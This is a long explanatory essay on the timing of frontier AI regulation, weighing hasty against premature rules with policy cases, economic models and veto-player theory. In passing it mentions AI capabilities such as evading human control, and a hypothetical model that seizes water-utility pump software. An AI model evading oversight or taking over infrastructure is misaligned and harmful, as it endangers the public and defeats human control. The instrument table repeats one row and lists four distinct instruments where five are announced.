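# Government Intervention in Frontier AI Development and the Risk of Hasty Regulation

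## What government intervention in frontier AI is, and what makes it hasty

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments intervene in frontier AI when they require, forbid or steer what these companies do as they train, test, release or sell a model. Intervention ranges from a statute with fines to a private letter to a single firm, and it includes non-binding pledges that companies sign at a government's invitation.

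Until 2023, developers released their models largely on their own judgement. Since then, several US states have passed laws on frontier models, and the White House has issued orders and drawn up an accord with the industry. People disagree about the timing of these measures as much as their content. Some fear that governments will write rules before anyone understands the risks, while others fear that delay will lead legislators to write worse rules in a rush after an incident.

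### What counts as a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 academics, policy researchers and AI company staff, gives an early definition. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition needs to cover models not yet proven dangerous, because many of the practices the paper proposes, such as risk assessment before release, have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

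The same authors concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation. They suggest training computation as a first proxy, but warn that better data or algorithms can reach the same capability with less of it. Legislators have adopted this proxy. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same computation threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One advantage of the proxy is that developers can calculate it before training begins. But it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do,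 so a threshold fixed in law can become outdated.

### The instruments

Governments have five main instruments. The table lists them from slowest to fastest, with typical times for the United States, though these vary widely.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Usual time | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, normally with the signature of a president or governor | Months to years | The legislature repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
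| Agency rule | A department or regulator, within powers that a statute gives it | A year or more with public comment; weeks or months for an interim rule | The agency writes a new rule, a court annuls it, or the legislature overrides it |
| Executive order | The president, or a governor within a state | Days to months of drafting; in force on signature | The same president or a successor revokes it, or a court blocks it |
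| Voluntary accord | Officials and the companies that sign | Days to weeks | A company stops complying |
| Voluntary accord | Officials and the companies that sign | Days to weeks | A company stops complying |

Federal statutes are slow to pass because a bill needs the consent of committees, both chambers and the president, and so faces many veto points. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

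Agencies normally publish a draft rule for public comment before it takes effect. An interim rule usually takes effect first, and the agency takes comments later. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress can also set a very short deadline for a rulemaking. One pending bill would give the Homeland Security Department 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

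An executive order directs federal agencies, and it reaches private companies only as far as existing statutes allow. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that it cannot repeal a state law either (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A new president can also quickly undo an order. President Biden's order of October 2023 required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. It lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026).

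Company-specific orders mostly draw on export-control law. The Commerce Department can put a foreign firm on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, or send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a given export needs a licence. In June 2026 the administration applied export-control authority to two models from Anthropic, an American developer. A voluntary accord, by contrast, depends only on the companies' consent. The White House presented one on 29 September 2026, the same day as an executive order on "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies can sign an accord in an afternoon, but the controls they promise can take months to build.

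People distrust the measures in the lower half of the table for other reasons besides speed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a spectrum of "extraordinary" intervention with three features. Such a measure is precautionary, meaning that it acts on harms that are expected but not yet observed. It restricts parties who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose tool a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on the spectrum and a licence for every new model much higher. They think the veto points make executive action tempting, because the president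 can act alone while Congress mostly cannot act.

### Fast, premature and hasty

Critics of a measure often use these three words as if they meant the same thing.

The word "fast" describes only how little time passes between a problem and the decision about it. Britain's Parliament has passed many bills in a day or two, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists those since 1974 by the reason the government gave. Many of them fixed problems in existing law. In 1994, Parliament found that the Railways Act 1993 would accidentally reduce the jurisdiction of the railway police, and each House passed a correction in one day. Another six months would probably not have improved it.

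A measure is hasty when the authorities adopt it with less evidence, consultation or drafting time than its effects warrant. The same Lords committee applied roughly this standard in 2009 to a bill on MPs' expenses. It doubted that a "cobbled together" bill, without proper scrutiny or public consultation, would rebuild public trust, according to UK Parliament's *Committee criticise fast tracking of Parliamentary Standards Bill* (2009). The committee was less worried about the quick passage of the 2017 bill that authorised Britain's notice of withdrawal from the European Union, because the text was short and simple, but it did not want the case to become a precedent for larger constitutional bills, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords Constitution Committee warns EU withdrawal bill should not set fast-tracking precedent*.

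A measure is premature if it is adopted before anyone understands the risk well enough to target it, even if its drafters took years. A measure can be both hasty and premature, but the two problems have different remedies. More hearings and another draft would improve a hasty rule, because people who weren't consulted already have the knowledge it lacks. More hearings on a premature rule would only produce more guesses, because nobody has that knowledge yet.

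### Four tests of haste

Four tests separate these cases. They are partly based on the questions that the Lords committee wanted ministers to answer whenever they fast-track a bill. Washminster's *Fast track legislation* (2009) reproduces those questions: why the hurry is necessary, how the government has made the most of the time for scrutiny, how much outside groups could influence the policy, and whether the bill contains a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless Parliament renews it.

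1. Time from trigger to decision. The trigger is the event or finding that prompted the measure. If legislators discuss a bill for two years and replace its text in the last weekend, the clock for the new text starts at that weekend.
2. Evidence available and disclosed. This covers what the decision-makers knew about the risk, and how much of it they published so that others could check it. A government may have good evidence and keep it secret, and outsiders then cannot tell its decision from a guess. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, made this complaint about federal decisions in the summer of 2026, which he called "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions" without a clear standard or a public explanation.
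3. Consultation of those affected. Fast-tracking a bill limits amendments and input from outside and can lead to poor legislation, as the Lords committee warned in UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill* (2020). Those affected include users and competitors as well as the developer.
4. Ease of reversal. Here it matters who can undo the measure, how quickly, and what damage will remain afterwards. An expiry date helps, though it does not bring back customers who left in the meantime.

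A short timeline is not enough to show that a rule is hasty, but it is a reason to apply the other three tests. The standard is stricter when the stakes are higher, so an order that lapses after a month can rest on thinner evidence than a permanent statute. The tests concern procedure and do not establish whether a rule is right, since a hasty rule may turn out well by luck and a careful one may fail.

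A hypothetical case shows how the tests work. A developer's own testers find that its new model can take over the software that runs water utilities' pumps. Two outside laboratories repeat the result within four days. On the ninth day, after hearing the developer, the utilities and the firms that sell the pump software, the regulator orders the developer to disable the model's access to outside networks for sixty days. The regulator also publishes the test results with the attack steps removed. The order is fast but not hasty, because independent laboratories confirmed the evidence, the public can read it, those with the most to lose were heard, and the order expires automatically. It would have been hasty if the regulator had acted on the second day, on an unpublished memo, without a hearing or an end date.

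The same country already had a law on the subject. Its parliament had spent three years on it and received hundreds of written submissions. The law required a permanent licence for every model above a fixed training size, on the theory that only very large models would ever threaten infrastructure. At that time no one had seen a model do so, and no one knew what size it would take. The model that seized the pumps turns out to be too small for the law to cover, while harmless large models wait for licences. Parliament took its time and consulted widely, but the law was still premature, because no evidence was available and only another statute can change it.

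### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem, an older idea from the study of technology, helps explain why this timing is so difficult. It is the gap between the speed at which a technology changes and the speed at which law does, and in AI the gap is wide. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) reports that the best models solved 1.96% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test in October 2023 and 49% in October 2024. An ordinary agency rulemaking that began in October 2023 might still have been collecting comments a year later. State legislators raise the same point against proposals in Congress to block state AI rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

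The British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can still steer it easily, but nobody can foresee which effects will need steering. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. The pacing problem seems to call for quicker law, but passing laws faster does not help lawmakers foresee those effects. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and the fourth test of haste follows the same idea.

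In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the first half of this dilemma from experience. He wrote that the right policies had been hard to design, even where the will existed, because AI's radical effects had not yet arrived and nobody knew their exact shape. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws. Amodei believed that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the months before he wrote, though his company has a stake in the outcome and others read the same evidence differently. If he is right, lawmakers are moving from the period when they know too little about AI to the period when it gets harder to steer. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, make this second half of the dilemma unusually severe in AI, because no government can recall a file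 that thousands of people have copied.

### Two rival claims

The first claim is that acting now produces bad rules. Kapoor and Narayanan make one of the more careful versions of this claim, about restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, so a ban on release gains little time, and a government that wants to keep the ban effective has to extend it, first to open-weight models and then to ordinary commercial access. They prefer spending on resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, power grids and laboratories to withstand an attack from any source. *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, objects that precaution starts from uncertainty about the risks and so gives little guidance on what to regulate. The essay recommends that governments prepare to regulate, with strong institutions, flexible powers and access to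 information.

The second claim is that waiting produces worse rules after a crisis. Anthropic made it in October 2024, when it urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and still fails to prevent the risks. The company doubted that Congress would act fast enough and wanted state laws as a backstop. Its post supports the urgency with figures on what models can do, but cites no past case in which delay led to rushed regulation.

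Each claim rests on a premise that its supporters tend not to state. Waiting helps only if knowledge improves faster than the chance to steer AI disappears. Acting early prevents a panic only if a government that already has a law is less likely to panic, which is far from obvious because legislators can add a rushed statute to a careful one. Both claims could also be true, since rules passed this year could be bad and rules passed the week after a disaster could be worse. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying this when they predict that policymakers who do not invest in resilience will end up with extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from Anthropic mainly on what a government should do before a crisis, though both sides favour transparency requirements.

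The disagreement in Congress is cruder. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that after a week of warnings from industry leaders in September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson told the laboratories to slow down on their own if they wanted to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate and decisive action. Most members then left Washington until after the election.

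### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, and the binding rules come from the states. California's law has applied since January, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a legal summary from late November. The federal administration relies mainly on the voluntary accord. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, convenes on 3 January. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author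 of the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes.

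## Arguments and models about when to regulate

Most people who disagree about when to regulate frontier AI accept that an early rule may miss the risk, while a late one may come after the damage. They disagree about facts: how much anyone knows about the risks today, how hard it is to correct a bad law, whether society can withdraw a harmful technology, and what legislators do after an incident. Some have changed their position as evidence came in, and their reasons show which facts matter to them.

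### How much evidence is enough

In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI regulation within eighteen months because models were improving quickly, although nobody had yet observed the harms it had in mind. The best model answered 77% of the hardest questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which human experts score 81%. Less than a year earlier, the top score had been 39%. Yet the company wrote that models still gave a would-be weapon maker relatively little help beyond existing software and the internet. It said rules should make developers publish their safety plans and test results, give them a reason to write good plans, and stay simple, because burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes. The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal statute.

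In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation. The shape of the risks was still unknown in 2023 and 2024, he argues, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, by his rough estimate, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A legislature needs far longer to rewrite a statute than the few weeks a company needs to rewrite its own policy.

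By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules under which independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he writes, could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He is still cautious about stricter controls, such as those on nuclear material, and would not write them until the dangers of AI look more like those of nuclear material.

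Like Amodei, Dean Ball, who started out sceptical, waited until he could see a capability before he supported regulation. Ball is an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he explained why he had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then supported its milder successor, SB 53. He had thought SB 1047's liability provisions premature. About a month after the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that the risks might arrive fairly soon. He saw enough in 2024 to support a disclosure law, while Amodei asked for binding tests only after Mythos Preview.

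In some cases, Ball accepts government action before any harm has occurred. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so governments were right to set standards for new encryption before anyone had built such a machine. He does not think AI as a whole is that well understood. For example, developers are looking for ways to let a model keep learning after release. If they give the model a much longer working memory, regulators could treat it much like current models. If the model instead rewrites its own parameters as it works, regulators would learn much less from testing it before release. Ball does not want a law that assumes either outcome.

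Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objected that the perfect moment may never come, because AI will keep changing. Governments that wait for clarity may then have no institutions ready, while those that regulate early can learn from their mistakes. Ball replied that he would bet his own money on a forecast he held with 60 or 70% confidence, but would need more confidence than that to recommend a law that binds everyone. But deciding not to regulate also exposes everyone to the consequences if the forecast is right.

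A panel that Newsom commissioned after his veto tried to set a more even standard in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The panel borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. The dilemma is that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but a government that waits may have no time to respond if capabilities jump suddenly. The panel argues that evidence includes well-founded prediction as well as observed harm, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Ball's encryption example rests on the same principle, so he and the panel differ mainly on how good the theory of AI risk is. To address the dilemma, the panel recommends requiring measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and incident reports.

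### Which mistakes are harder to undo

Ball's main fear is lock-in. He worries that a few AI companies will hold most of the economic power, and he thinks openly available models might prevent this. He fears that a rule written now could cripple those models by accident. He admits that he may be wrong and that open models may turn out to be terrible, but he sees this uncertainty as a reason not to settle the question yet. He also expects interest groups to try to take over any new regulator. Once AI threatens the jobs of teachers or actors, he expects their unions to press an office created to prevent catastrophes to protect those jobs instead. He cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that reserve mental health services for humans as an early sign of this.

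In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) claim that legislators err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, firms plan around it and hire people to comply with it, who then have an interest in keeping it. California's flammability rule for furniture fabric became a national standard in practice, and it spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier expect a similar problem with laws that apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Legislators meant these laws for a handful of very large models, but each year the threshold covers a larger number of ordinary ones.

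These examples show that bad rules survive, but not that legislators wrote them in a hurry, and Dickinson and Frazier do not count the cases in which delay did the harm. Tobacco is one such case. Bommasani and colleagues recount that strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule came only in 1966. It required one mild sentence on each packet, as the companies had lobbied for, and weak federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts. Congress acted late, and lock-in then protected a rule that was too weak. Ball, Dickinson and Frazier say little about this possibility.

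The California panel's other answer is that technology also becomes harder to change over time. Engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community, and academics warned about its security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself onto 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. He was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002, so many companies and users depended on the network that it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost at "millions of dollars" a year in one sentence and consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP in the next, figures too far apart to be useful. The comparison is also limited because the US government paid for the early internet and could have changed its design without regulating anyone, whereas private companies build frontier AI.

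### Courts, resilience and the race with China

Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, because judges already know how to handle defamation, defective products and negligence, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislator could have predicted. They answer the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that slowness is better than making an error permanent. Bommasani and colleagues see the Morris case as a warning against this approach, because a trial deals with one incident after the fact and does not fix the underlying weakness. Ball also doubts the approach in extreme cases, since the right to sue a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would not be worth much. Courts therefore suit harms that are common and small enough for someone to pay for, but not the catastrophes at issue in frontier AI policy, which are rare and too large to compensate.

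In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restriction, partly because of how earlier restrictions turned out. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which inspectors can track, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free programs that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have also been available for years, and defenders coped by using them on their own systems.

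The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, so governments may have to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to spread, so they want people who hold this view to say where restrictions should end, and whether they would also require approval for every release or prevent researchers from moving abroad.

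Resilience also has weak points. Amodei warns that in biology attackers may have a large advantage over defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA regardless of which model the attacker used. They find it harder to explain who would do the work. Resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to cooperate for years, and they admit that the US government is bad at this. If Congress cannot pass a narrow AI law, it may not fund security for rural hospitals either. They also concede that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

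Another argument for waiting, or for never regulating, is that any delay in AI development helps China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a way to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief lead. Kapoor and Narayanan also note how quickly capabilities spread, and conclude that restricting releases achieves little. Both conclusions can hold, because rapid spread reduces the value of being first and the benefit of holding a model back. Protections that work against any country's model, such as the DNA screening that both works list, remain useful. Abiri's claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it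 concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

### Option value

Economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for information since at least the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wild area. The planner can wait and build later, but cannot restore the land after building if it turns out to have been worth more untouched. The planner should therefore require more than a small expected profit before building, even if the planner is not averse to risk. The extra amount required is the option value, which is the value of keeping the decision open.

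Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that builds now expects to gain $600. A company that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, expects to gain $773 in today's money. Waiting is therefore better, even though the company would also expect a profit from building now.

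Waiting has option value only if the decision is hard to reverse, if useful information will arrive, and if that information could change the decision. Both sides of the AI dispute can claim option value because they have different irreversible acts in mind. Ball, Dickinson and Frazier want to keep legal options open because a statute is hard to repeal, while safety advocates want to preserve choices about the technology because nobody can recall an open-weight model. A legislature that waits can still pass any law later, but by then developers may have released models that no law can reach.

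### Two models of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examine what option value implies when adopting a technology may be irreversible. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. With each year that passes without a disaster, people think one is a little less likely. If a disaster does happen, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more the technology has improved by then.

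A planner who cares about the whole society should let a sector switch when the gain exceeds the expected loss. When the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in the numerical example that Acemoglu and Lensman give, the condition is:

Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [ Q<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1) Q<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) ]

Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the current output of the new and old technologies, and g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates. On the right, μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The expression in brackets is what a sector that could not switch back would lose over all future years, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's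 damage exceeds its output. That damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value the future than the present.

In the early years, the belief in a disaster (μ) is high and the new technology is barely better than the old one, so almost no sector should switch. As that belief fades and the gap in output widens, sectors should switch faster and faster. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average if it is coming and do damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. In the formula, a higher g<sub>N</sub> shrinks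 ρ − g<sub>N</sub>, which increases the loss in the brackets.

The numbers of years mean little by themselves, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose several inputs for illustration. The speed of learning matters most. If a disaster would become apparent after two years on average instead of twenty, with the rest of the slower-growth case unchanged, their formula gives full adoption in about twelve years. They call the model a first attempt and advise caution with its conclusions.

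In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the new technology too early because they count only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for example, can profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on free adoption if it keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. This policy starts strict and loosens with experience, whereas Amodei's began with disclosure and became stricter. The policies differ because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the regulator already has some idea which sectors face the worst damage, while in Amodei's account nobody knew in 2023 where the damage would fall. A ban by sector is also hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic argued in its 2024 post that because the same chatbot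 serves every purpose, it makes more sense for consumer products to regulate the underlying model than each use.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms appear only when people use the technology, and that wider use reveals them sooner. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, people learn about the danger merely because time passes, as they might if researchers could find every harm in a laboratory. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also causes damage of 3 in each. Use in the first period then loses 0.2 on average, but full use reveals whether the damage is real. If it is, society stops using AI, and if it is not, society gains 1 in the second period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 60% chance of that gain is worth 0.54 today,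 which is more than the expected loss of 0.2, so society should adopt AI at once.

This result depends on being able to stop using the technology. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds the same reason for caution as Acemoglu and Lensman, although some early use may still be worthwhile because people learn from it. His argument for speed therefore fits a model that runs on a company's own servers, which the company can withdraw, much better than an open-weight model. The argument also assumes that someone notices the harm and reports it, so even a government that favours rapid adoption has a reason to want incident reporting.

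### An invented example of acting now or waiting

Both models concern how fast society adopts a technology. Deciding when to pass a law requires a different calculation, because a law can also become locked in and because an incident may force the legislature to act. The numbers below are invented.

A legislature can pass an AI rule now at a cost of 30. With a probability of 0.4, the rule fits the real risk and yields 100, a net gain of 70. Otherwise it yields nothing. A misfit stays in force with probability L, which measures lock-in, and the net result is −30. If it does not stay in force, the legislature replaces it after it has cost 10, and the new rule fits and is worth a net 40. The total in that case is 30. The later rule is worth less than an early success because it protects people for fewer years. Acting now is therefore worth

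0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × [ L × (−30) + (1 − L) × 30 ] = 46 − 36L.

If the legislature waits, it can learn what the risk looks like and pass a rule that fits it, with a net value of 40. But with probability q, an incident happens first and legislators rush through a law with a net value of −40. The expected value of waiting is therefore 40 × (1 − q) − 40 × q, or 40 − 80q. Acting now is better when L is below (6 + 80q)/36.

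| Chance of an incident and a rushed law (q) | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.39 |
| 0.375 | 10 | 1 |

If there is no danger of a rushed law, the legislature should act now only if it would almost always repair a bad rule. If the danger is 37.5%, it should act now unless bad rules are certain to stay in force, in which case acting now is no worse than waiting. With the other numbers fixed, the best timing depends on L, the chance that a bad rule stays in force, and q, the chance of a rushed law. Ball, Dickinson and Frazier believe that L is high, and Anthropic's warning about knee-jerk regulation implies that q is high, but neither side has estimated these chances. A sunset clause would lower L directly.

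Amodei's change of mind concerns the 0.4, the chance that a rule written today fits the risk. If that chance rises to 0.7, acting now is worth 58 − 18L, which beats waiting for any L below 1, even if q is zero. So someone who thinks Mythos Preview made the risks clear can accept everything Ball says about lock-in and still want a law this year. The example also leaves out the harm from the incident itself. If an early rule would have prevented some of that harm, the case for acting now is stronger than the table suggests.

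### Whether an early law prevents a rushed one

The table assumes that a legislature which acts now is safe from a rushed law later. If legislators are just as likely to replace an existing rule with a rushed one as to write a rushed one from scratch, acting now is worth (1 − q) × (46 − 36L) − 40q, and waiting is worth (1 − q) × 40 − 40q. Acting now is then better only if L is below 0.17, whatever the chance of an incident, q. The argument that governments should regulate early to avoid a panic therefore depends entirely on how much an early law reduces the chance of a rushed one. If it halves that chance, the threshold for L at a q of 0.375 is 0.68, compared with 1 under the table's assumption.

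These sources offer little evidence on whether existing laws reduce pressure for new ones, and that evidence is mixed. Congress had passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act two years before the Morris program spread, so prosecutors had a law to use. But policymakers kept responding to individual incidents without addressing the structure of the network. Perhaps the existing law reduced some of the pressure for any new law, good or bad. In September 2026, Hakeem Jeffries demanded immediate federal action even though California, New York and Illinois already had transparency laws. These state laws mostly require disclosure, though, and a federal law with binding tests might have had a different effect.

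An early law might also make a rushed law less bad without making it less likely. Legislators who must write a bill in a week can borrow definitions that companies and courts have already worked with, and consult an office that has read the companies' incident reports for two years. If this help raised the value of the rushed law from −40 to zero, acting now would be better at a q of 0.375 for any L below 0.83, even if it had no effect on the chance of a panic. Disclosure rules suit this purpose well because they cost little and produce the information that a later law needs. A permanent regulator would bring more expertise to the emergency, but it would also give legislators an existing body to which they could add new powers, and Ball fears they would use the regulator for purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk.

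## Theories of why slow institutions sometimes act in a rush

In the hypothetical example of acting now or waiting, much depended on q, the chance that an incident pushes legislators into a rushed law. Political scientists have long studied how institutions leave a problem alone for years and then act on it within days, and their theories suggest what makes q high or low.

### A bill with eight hurdles

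Suppose a bill must clear eight veto points: a subcommittee, a full committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then a conference between the chambers, and finally the president. If the bill has a 70% chance of clearing each one, independently of the others, its chance of becoming law is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6%. If a crisis raises the chance at each stage to 95%, the bill's chance of becoming law rises to about 66%. Increasing the chance at each stage by just over a third therefore makes the bill more than eleven times as likely to become law.

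Independence means that clearing one stage does not make a bill more likely to clear the next. The stages in Congress are not fully independent, because the same party leaders influence several of them and a well-sponsored bill does well at most of them. If all eight stages always made the same decision, the bill would pass 70% of the time in normal years and 95% in a crisis. The sudden jump therefore depends on the stages being at least partly independent.

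Bills also differ in quality. Suppose that half are sound and half are flawed, and that in normal times each stage passes 80% of the sound bills that reach it but only 60% of the flawed ones. After eight stages, 17% of the sound bills and 1.7% of the flawed ones have become law, so about one new law in eleven is flawed. If each stage passes 95% of both kinds in a crisis, half of the new laws are flawed. Even if each stage still filters slightly, passing 97% of sound bills and 93% of flawed ones, 42% of the new laws are flawed.

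Legislative stages correct fewer mistakes in a crisis because most corrections depend on the threat to block a bill. A committee chair can demand an amendment if the sponsors believe the chair might otherwise hold up the bill. After an attack, a chair who holds up the bill risks being blamed for the next attack. Legislators also don't want to spend weeks on hearings, and they may assume that an earlier committee has already checked the text.

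### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis offers an explanation for the probabilities that the example assumes. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president, whose veto two-thirds of both chambers can override. A player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no obstacle, so a process with eight stages may have only two or three real veto players.

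In a hypothetical example, AI rules range from 0 (no federal duties) to 10 (a licence for every model), and current law is at 0. The House prefers 5, the Senate 4 and the president 1, and each accepts any rule closer to its preference than 0 is. The House will therefore accept anything up to 10 and the Senate anything up to 8, but the president only accepts rules up to 2, so 2 is the limit. If an incident moves the president's preference from 1 to 4, the limit rises to 8, even though neither chamber's preference has changed. Whoever drafts the bill can choose from this wider range, and has the most freedom when the others have no time to amend it.

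The same arithmetic produces lock-in. If the new rule is set at 4.5, the House wants it stricter but the Senate and the president want it looser, so it doesn't change.

For AI, the theory predicts a long wait followed by a large change once the most reluctant player becomes willing to act. In January 2027 that player will probably be the president, because the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress.

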